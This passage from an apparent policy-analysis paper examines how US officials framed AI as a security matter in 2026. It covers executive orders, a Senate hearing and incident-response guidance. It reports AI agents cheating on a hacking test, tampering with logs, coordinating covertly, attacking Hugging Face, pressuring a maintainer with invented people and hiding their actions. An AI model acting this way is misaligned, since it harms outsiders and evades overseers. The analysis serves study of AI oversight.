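In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health" (0.52), as in the rules for machines or medical devices. In the American texts it was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), which are engineering qualities. Education, employment and finance were also among the most influential terms in the American texts. In the Chinese texts the nearest term was "stability" (0.24). Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the renaming of the British institute would be hard to translate. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for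 different things, which may hide a lack of agreement on what to regulate.

The European result is well supported, but the American one is not. Each window covers 15 words and advances one word at a time, so a single mention of a word appears in 15 windows. "Safety" appears in 280 American windows and "robustness" in 15, and the scores imply a total of about 2,000. By chance, the two terms would share about two windows, but they share 14, which produces the score of 0.38. The link between them thus appears to rest on one mention of "robustness", right next to "safety". Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

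The two studies show that American civilian policy before 2026 mostly described AI in terms of risk, regulation and particular industries, while the language of threat came mainly from bodies with a defense mission. Neither study covers the documents of June 2026 or examines whether any audience accepted a claim that AI was a threat. The NSA gained its role in the June order without a long public campaign to describe AI as a threat to survival.

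### Securitization or routine growth

The June order was mostly a routine expansion of security work, sped up by alarm over one model. Trump wrote of "new national security considerations" but did not claim a threat to survival. He suspended no law and gave no agency emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every powerful model would probably require securitization first, and Trump expressly declined to create even a licensing rule.

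The NSA also had a role well before Anthropic announced Mythos. It had an AI Security Center in 2023 and was instructed in 2024 to run classified cyber tests. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, the alarm probably affected the timing more than the choice of agency. The NSA's knowledge of hacking is a sensible reason to choose it. But CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations and could work in classified settings, and the government has not said publicly whether anyone considered giving CAISI the decision.

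The case for calling this securitization rests mainly on secrecy. Trump classified the benchmarks, so the public cannot know what makes the government consider a commercial product dangerous. Agencies routinely classify tests of hacking ability, so he broke no normal rule, but a secret threshold for products on general sale is less usual. The Paris School explains the shift better than the Copenhagen School, because authority moved through staff, tests and clearances, without a dramatic speech or a vote. Congress had reversed a similar transfer of authority in the 1980s after banks and database companies objected. AI companies had much less reason to object, because the review was voluntary and could not block a release.

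The order and its supporters focused mainly on attackers. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. One of the laws he cited was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury had convicted Robert Tappan Morris. This approach assumes that a person is using the agent. None of these documents assigned anyone to stop a model that was hacking on its own initiative. In July 2026 the agencies were still within their 60-day deadline for developing tests of how well a model could hack. Trump addressed the subject again in an order on September 29.

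### The five questions

| Question | The renamed institutes (2025) | The June order and memorandum (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Kyle and Lutnick spoke of security risks, but neither claimed that survival was at stake | Trump spoke of national security, mainly because of attackers who might use AI |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | British citizens and national security; American security and innovation | Government networks, critical infrastructure and the American lead in AI |
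| Who accepted the claim? | No outside audience had to | Congress did not vote, but the review works only if AI companies agree to take part |
| What extraordinary measures followed? | None | No emergency powers, though the benchmarks are secret |
| Which body gained authority? | No security agency, though both institutes worked more closely with them | Chiefly the NSA, with new tasks for the Treasury and CISA |

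## How the rogue agent incidents of 2026 were described

The June documents dealt mainly with people who use AI to break into computers. From July 2026, companies disclosed incidents in which AI agents attacked outsiders without being told to. Within weeks, politicians, researchers and journalists had variously called these events a testing mistake, a crime, a warning about loss of control or a danger to the nation. Some did so before the public knew that hundreds of agents had taken part.

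### What the agents did

In early July, OpenAI ran many agents through a difficult test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unapproved message board, where they sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and software.

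The agents began by cheating on a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across all of it. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the agents wanted the answers to the test.

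The agents also divided up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the message board was running out of computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more. The successor then assigned jobs to the others.

Accounts of the incident differ on how many agents were involved and how long it lasted. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), whereas Axios gives "tens of thousands". Transformer describes the attack as a weekend's work, while the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) says the agents roamed the internet for four days.

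METR's figures are the most trustworthy. Its staff and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, and Redwood Research states that the investigators took no payment from the company. But OpenAI decided that the incident ran from July 7 to 13. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says there were several rogue swarms, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's systems. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he complains that METR could investigate only one of them. The figures therefore describe one incident well but do not show how common such incidents were.

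About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into the live systems of three organizations. OpenAI then reported a similar case, in which a model found login details and used them to operate a real website. Transformer explains that in these cases an outside testing company, Irregular, had given the models internet access by mistake, so the models had not escaped containment.

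The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the next case during its own tests. It had given agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to see how well they could hack a simulated network. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no harm from the incident, though the behavior had begun three days earlier.

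By the end of September, AI companies had also disclosed cases in which their models hacked government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

### How far this was an outbreak

The Hugging Face incident was an outbreak because about 700 agents attacked an outside company at once, but a determined attempt to stop it would have succeeded. *On the Loose*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the model's weights stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. The agents did not copy the weights or look for other computers to run on, so as a last resort somebody could have found the right machines and unplugged them.

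The AISI case was smaller. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and AISI could end the runs at any time. However, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

None of the companies or investigators has reported an agent that kept running beyond its developer's or tester's reach, though Kokotajlo's other swarms make a stronger claim unwise. The Morris worm was harder to stop in this respect because it ran on other people's computers. The weakness in 2026 was detection. In every case Transformer reviewed, people took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to notice what was happening. Even if a developer can end an outbreak at any time, it may do a good deal of damage before the developer knows about it.

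### A testing failure

People who work with software tended to describe the incidents as failed tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the attack on Hugging Face "an accidental cyber-attack" in his summary of METR's findings. AISI took much of the blame for its own case. Its staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to the agent unless it went out of bounds.

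If the incidents were testing failures, the people who run the tests can fix the problem. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks can be solved as intended. None of these changes requires a new law or gives anyone new authority.

Better tests would probably have prevented most of what happened that summer, but they would not have stopped the models from breaking rules. AISI found that agents sometimes exceeded the limits set for them even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The problem also extended beyond one laboratory. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington defense think tank, cites a METR finding that at least one in six of leading models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. Outside of tests, some customers and company employees already use models without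 the usual safeguards.

### A crime or a defective product

Representative Ted Lieu's office said the attack "would be a felony" if a human had done it. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had broken the state's law on unauthorized computer access. The group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and did not seek money. According to Liu, OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

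A crime usually requires someone with a guilty mind, and as the Morris case suggested, such a person may be hard to find when an agent chose its own target. One advantage of calling an incident a crime is that courts and police are familiar institutions with public procedures, but everyone involved might go free under existing criminal law.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," Roll Call reported. He argued that a company should pay if it makes the product recklessly and the product shuts down a hospital's emergency room. Describing agents this way avoids the question of their intentions. It also addresses Deudney's worry about distraction, because it keeps attention on the manufacturer.

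Toh (2026) looked beyond single companies in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. He urged the government to examine "systemic failures" with a view to regulation. His approach is closer to riskification because it deals with the conditions that produce such incidents.

### A warning shot

Many AI safety researchers saw the incidents as early, survivable examples of people losing control of AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also used the phrase "warning shot". Paul Christiano, who had recently led AI safety work at CAISI, wrote that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent" and that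 more powerful ones would probably also take unintended actions to succeed.

The phrase "warning shot" follows the plot that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde identified in effective security claims. It implies a worse attack to come, a last chance to prevent it and a way out for people who heed the warning. The phrase does not quite fit the incidents, because whoever fires a warning shot normally wants to be noticed, and these agents tried to hide what they were doing.

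Whether the warning is justified depends on how later models and their developers will behave. The incidents show that current models will deceive people and break into systems in pursuit of a test score, but not that later models will do the same on a larger scale or that developers will fail to correct the behavior. The researchers have good reasons to expect trouble, based partly on the July incidents and partly on wider evidence about training and monitoring.

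The warning does not point to any particular institution, which is why both sides in the researchers' dispute could use it.

### A threat to national security

Politicians described the attack as a national security matter early on. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "an unprecedented security incident" about a week after OpenAI disclosed it. According to the committee's account of her remarks, she asked the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models, with the national laboratories and experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague proposed to let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in what their bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office.

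Cantwell spoke of "one of its advanced models" breaking out. METR did not publish its figures on the 1,200 agents until late August, so the size of the swarm cannot explain why politicians first used the language of security. The kind of event seems to have been enough to prompt it. People already associate hacking with foreign spies and criminals, and the Copenhagen School lists this kind of familiarity among its facilitating conditions.

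When the figures did appear, they made the security description easier to believe. Defense One (2026), which covers the armed forces, described an "AI breakout" in which hundreds of agents collaborated, disguised their actions and were "even sacrificing themselves". It quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones.

### The objection to the word "rogue"

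People call states and elephants "rogue" when they have broken away and follow their own purposes. A skeptic can argue that the word makes badly supervised software sound like a villain and adds to the hype about AI. Words such as "sacrificing" and "boss" have the same effect, because they make a batch of computer processes sound like a gang with loyalties. Khlaaf and West expressed a related suspicion in 2025, when they treated the danger of AI systems acting on their own as speculative.

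A fair amount of the evidence supports this objection. The agents were trying to complete tests that people had given them, and nobody has shown that they wanted freedom or power for its own sake. In several cases their testers had connected them to the internet. AISI, which calls the behavior "unsanctioned" instead, warns that its test design partly enabled what happened and that it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

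But an accident with a badly configured tool does not usually involve a cover-up. The agents in the OpenAI test tried to disguise how they had completed their tasks. When somebody challenged the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Transformer notes that the agent at one point carried on after recognizing that it was on the "real GitHub", the public site where programmers share code. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the OpenAI agents knew their actions were out of scope.

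"Rogue" is therefore accurate about authorization and control, since the agents did things that neither their developers nor their users had approved, and went unchecked for days. But the word can mislead people about responsibility. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley accused AI executives of announcing that their product was out of control and then adding, "But we're not responsible for it". Although Hawley was caricaturing the executives' position, the word can deflect responsibility, because saying that a company's agent "went rogue" makes the company sound more like a victim than saying that its test harmed a stranger.

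### The Senate hearing of September 30

Hawley made these remarks while chairing a September 30 hearing of a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title is a nearly complete securitizing move, since it names a threat, calls its actions attacks, and makes the American homeland the referent object. The committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses from two AI evaluation groups, a law school and an industrial security company, and Kokotajlo also testified. Hawley said he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

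In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) spoke first about the facts of the Hugging Face attack. In his written statement, he called it critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done. He also discussed how to anticipate future incidents.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies AI models that deceive people. He wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as a company's employees throughout a model's development. He also asked for stronger monitoring, and for companies to keep each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) readable. Investigators rely on this reasoning to learn why an agent did something.

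One of Hobbhahn's answers suggests later incidents may be harder to describe than July's. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn said "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something else the year before. METR's investigators could read and quote the agents' reasoning and messages. Otherwise, they would have had much more trouble telling an attempt to cheat on a test from a deliberate attack, and officials would have had more freedom to choose the description they preferred.

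Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked for strict liability when AI agents cause serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that companies would pay for these harms whether or not they were careless. He also suggested letting victims sue AI developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and called for a general privacy law. Ohm thought existing law on negligence and defective products might cover some cases, but expected years of confusing court decisions if Congress did nothing.

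Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, wanted better rules for sharing information about attacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. He cited an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system helped the attacker find the control network and try thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A person was directing the attack, so the AI was not rogue. The hearing's title covered both rogue AI and people using AI to carry out attacks, but a liability rule for developers and a change of passwords address different dangers.

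Kokotajlo asked that companies be required to disclose much more, including records of incidents and how they divide their computing power, and that they use less of that power to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10 percent. He feared that AI systems would otherwise soon be designing their successors, with people depending on the systems' own explanations of what they were doing. This was the largest danger anyone raised at the hearing, and it extended well beyond the homeland.

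In press accounts of the hearing, no witness asked for new powers for an intelligence agency. The witnesses mostly asked for disclosure, testing and liability measures, which are tools of ordinary regulation. Several senators also treated the matter as one for ordinary law, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that voluntary promises from companies would not be enough.

The most explicit claim about survival at the hearing was about China. Senator Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst, another Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of her concern. Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate freely in its own country.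 His point was good, but a government can want obedient AI and still race to build it.

The exchange resembles the pattern Sears described, in which fear of a rival displaces fear of a shared danger. Senators had come to discuss American agents that had attacked a company without foreign help, and several ended up talking about Beijing. They did not necessarily ignore the agents, since Scott and Ernst could argue against slowing down without denying that the incidents were serious.

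*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) uses security language to describe the software itself, comparing a scheming model to "a new kind of insider threat". Security agencies use that term for employees who betray an organization, and they have long experience of vetting and watching staff. The comparison is apt because an agent with a company's passwords can do what a disloyal employee can. It also suggests that people who hunt for disloyal employees should supervise AI.

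### "Sovereign" agents

Around the beginning of November, CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* described a more durable danger. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI, names Ben Hayum as the main author of *Sovereign Agents*. It quotes the definition of sovereign agents as agents outside human control that "pursue open-ended, evolving survival", and the warning that if such agents "are not already possible, they will be soon".

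The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not meet this definition, because they were seeking answers to a test and depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. Hyperdimensional made the same distinction, calling them rogue but "not truly sovereign". The distinction is useful because a kill switch (any method a developer has for shutting down its own model) works against rogue agents that are not sovereign but may fail against sovereign ones. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) called sovereign agents a threat to national security.

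National security is thus the most prominent referent object, as one would expect from a defense think tank, though an irreversible loss of control would be unlikely to affect only one country. On this argument, a shutdown order to the developer would also no longer be enough. Civilian regulators are well suited to preventing an escape, but intelligence agencies and the police are better suited to pursuing agents across other people's networks.

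"Sovereign" may be a more powerful word than "rogue". A rogue has broken the rules of some authority, which can in principle bring it back under control, whereas a sovereign recognizes no higher authority. In international politics the word is normally used of states, so calling software sovereign comes close to naming it as a rival power, and governments normally deal with rival powers through diplomats, spies and soldiers. The word is a reasonable technical label for an agent that no longer needs its developer, but it would become misleading if officials applied it to agents that a company could still switch off.

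The people who describe these dangers also move between AI research and defense policy. CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules* (2026) identifies Painter as both METR's president and a CNAS adjunct senior fellow. Bigo would see this as the beginning of a professional field. One shared affiliation proves little, but it does mean that METR's findings can reach defense officials through people they already know, which is probably an advantage for a small nonprofit.

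### Sanders's "national emergency"

On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. He warned that it threatened the "very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He wanted Congress to ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until new safeguards were in place. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described this as part of a political strategy "centered on human survival".

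Sanders combined the two kinds of securitization that Futerman had treated as opposites, describing a national emergency in which the referent object was humanity. He also listed dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy and children, which are serious but do not threaten survival. A broad list can win more allies, but it makes the central claim less distinct.

"National emergency" has a legal meaning in the United States. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can declare one. A declaration can open up special powers, but Sanders was not asking for those. He used the language of emergency to demand that Congress pass a law, after a debate and a vote. A ban on a whole line of research would be drastic, but passing bans is a normal part of a legislature's work. By the Copenhagen School's standard, Sanders made a strong securitizing move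 and asked for a mostly political remedy.

His reasoning was also more cautious than his headline. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella reports that he expected some people to call him "an alarmist" and accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". This argument from precaution does not depend on showing that disaster is near.

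The public may be receptive. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Studies of securitization often lack this kind of independent evidence of acceptance. Sanders also pointed to the November elections, in which voters approved 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centers. Those votes are weaker evidence, since people can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills without fearing extinction.

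But the public audience cannot grant what Sanders wants. He needs majorities in both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Gioino expects him to have a Democratic Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January 2027, but Peters's remarks at the September hearing suggest that some Democrats will be unwilling to halt American development while China continues. Officials could also accept Sanders's description of AI as a national emergency but reject his ban. They would then have a reason for urgent action but would still have to decide who should take it.

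### The five questions

| Question | Senate hearing (September 30) | CNAS on sovereign agents (November) | Sanders's speech (December 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Hawley's subcommittee and several witnesses | Hayum and colleagues at the think tank | Sanders |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | The American homeland, though Kokotajlo's concern was wider | Chiefly national security | Humanity, along with American jobs, privacy and democracy |
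| Who accepted the claim? | Senators of both parties took the danger seriously but disagreed about regulation | No government body on record | Many Americans share the fear, but Congress has not passed his ban |
| What extraordinary measures followed? | None from the hearing itself | None traced to it | None |
| Which body gained authority? | None from the hearing itself | None | None |

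## What governments did after the 2026 incidents

The Copenhagen School would predict extraordinary measures in the months after July 2026 only if the relevant audience accepted a claim that survival was at stake. The Paris School would expect security agencies to gain authority through routine administration even without such a claim. The American response fits both predictions. President Trump declared no emergency and asked AI companies to police themselves, but he also put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy, and a Pentagon official got the job of designing the system companies will use to report incidents.

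### A new name and a voluntary accord

On September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Trump also called on Congress to write the term into law, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Researchers such as Aschenbrenner use "superintelligence" only for AI that would far surpass people, whereas the new federal term also covers ordinary systems, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

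Trump's order resembles a speech act in Wæver's sense, since it changed what the government calls AI by declaring the change. By October 16, the NSA (2026) was calling its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI had become CAISSI. But the order was not a securitizing move, because the new term is praise for AI rather than a warning about it. The term may even make warnings harder to phrase. If Congress adopted it for all AI, legislators who want to ban superintelligence would need another word for that technology.

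The same day, six company leaders joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

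1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

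They also agreed that companies should keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. That clause covers the behavior seen since July, which Trump's June order on AI hacking skills did not cover.

Banks and other large companies have long used similar layers to manage their own risks. The accord is therefore close to Corry's riskification, except that each company governs its own risk and the state only watches. The auditors report to the company's board. Nobody can fine a signatory that ignores the auditors, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

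Basu notes that, while OpenAI was presenting new products that day, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If so, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but nobody with power listened to them. The accord might fail for the same reason. Only the board committee addresses this problem directly, and it would work only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

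Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

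### The intelligence director's task force

Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

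DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, in addition to a director of national intelligence's normal job of coordinating the spy agencies. None of the task force's four leaders came from the Commerce Department, which houses NIST and CAISI.

Clayton's title is only limited evidence that Trump saw AI as a security threat. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, during Trump's first term, and Trump may have wanted him for that experience or simply because he trusts him. Trump did not justify the choice by claiming that AI threatened the nation. He said the task force would make sure that America continued to lead the world in super intelligence, and that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.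 Still, the job gives Clayton's office a reason to hire AI staff and collect information about the companies, and it could keep both after he leaves. If a future president gave the task force to somebody outside intelligence, that would be good evidence that Trump had picked Clayton for reasons other than his intelligence post.

The task force's first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic reported the incident itself.

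The task force's leaders nevertheless told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and warned that delay and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not say what they would do to a company that delayed. They held their first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

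The task force then assigned Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to run a working group on the accord. It assigned Michael to build the system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards) and other problems.

Five months earlier, incident response had looked like a civilian job. *AI Incident Management* (2026), a May presentation by M. S. Raunak of NIST and Peter Cihon of CAISI, quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, under which NIST, including CAISI, would lead the work with industry to bring AI into standards and response frameworks. Michael did not exactly take this job from NIST, since a standard for responding to incidents is different from a channel for reporting them. But whoever runs the channel learns about incidents first and has the most regular contact with the companies. CISA was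 an obvious civilian candidate to run it, because Congress had told the agency in 2022 to start collecting reports of serious cyber incidents from critical infrastructure.

Michael's assignment fits the Paris School's account better than anything else in the autumn of 2026. At an administrative meeting, a defense official gained a central position in AI safety, and neither he nor anyone else on the task force had to persuade an audience that survival was at stake.

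### What counts as a control incident

The day after the task force met, NIST's CAISSI, the NSA's renamed center and CISA released ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments where developers test models.

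The definition of AI incident response in Trump's June memorandum hardly fit disobedient agents. NIST, NSA and CISA filled this gap by defining an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or ability to oversee the agents. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

Hoefer distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both. The visa applications were only a control incident, because the model used a public form and did not break into any system. The attempted attack on the Monterrey water utility was only a cybersecurity incident, because a person directed it. Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys hidden instructions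 planted by an outsider, does not count as a control incident either.

The agencies' term is calmer than "rogue". It draws attention to the operator's controls, much as "industrial accident" draws attention to a factory's, and it covers events that harm nobody outside the company. The press immediately went back to "rogue", as in Townsend's (2026) article *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

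The definition can be hard to apply because it depends on who gave the agent its instructions. In the first hours of an outbreak, nobody may know whether a foreign service planted an instruction or the agent escaped on its own. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what the agents did, which would help to establish this later. They also want companies to find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting an agent.

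The agencies also included near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents but did not. This is a good idea borrowed from aviation, where investigators can learn more about which safeguards fail repeatedly from a hundred close calls than from a single crash.

Press accounts differ on who led this work. Johnson's article credits CISA and the NSA, whereas the headline of Parnes (2026), *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, names only NIST. The document itself lists CAISSI first and the NSA second. Whichever agency led, the civilian institute had regained some influence. Trump had given it no role in the June order, which dealt with hacking skill, but the government needed people who study how models behave to address agents that disobey.

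### Who gets to read the reports

The ten practices include notifying the government, telling the people affected and sharing information publicly. The agencies marked the document for unlimited distribution. The document does not bind Michael, who could design a system in which only the Pentagon sees companies' reports.

Companies might welcome such an arrangement. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal exactly what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Aviation regulators handle the problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. A defense department could simply classify AI companies' reports. Secrecy would appeal to the agency because it protects sensitive methods, and to the company because it keeps the report from people who might sue. Commercial interests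 helped to stop the NSA in the 1980s, but this time they could favor the security agency.

Parnes, whose article appeared in early December, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A case in Philadelphia supports him. In July, an Anthropic model sent the city's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discover them would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week or two. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident, so better monitoring would have helped the police more than faster reporting.

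By December, officials were again paying more attention to people who attack with AI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA published advice on containing break-ins by AI agents more quickly, as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more of them. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, testified on such attacks before two House subcommittees. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he urged Congress to strengthen the country's institutions before "the coming storm". Faster containment would also help against rogue agents, since a hospital that can isolate an infected machine in minutes benefits whether or not a person sent the intruder. But an agency that focuses on criminals will buy tools and hire staff to catch them, and may pay less attention to AI developers' own controls.

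### Investigations

The FBI also became involved after the incidents, and Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI. Such investigations are ordinary law enforcement, and a company can contest them in court. They may also reveal facts that a voluntary report would omit, because investigators can usually demand documents.

A criminal case would face the problem of intent that the Morris case raised. Civil claims avoid that problem if a court accepts that a company was careless. A state can also act while Congress is still debating. But it has no authority over how a model is trained in another state, and few states have experts who could tell a serious control failure from a badly configured test.

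### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving authority over advanced AI to several bodies, but none of the main proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the ban would criminalize today's AI. In November, Casar set a narrower goal for the next Congress of banning AI that builds better AI.

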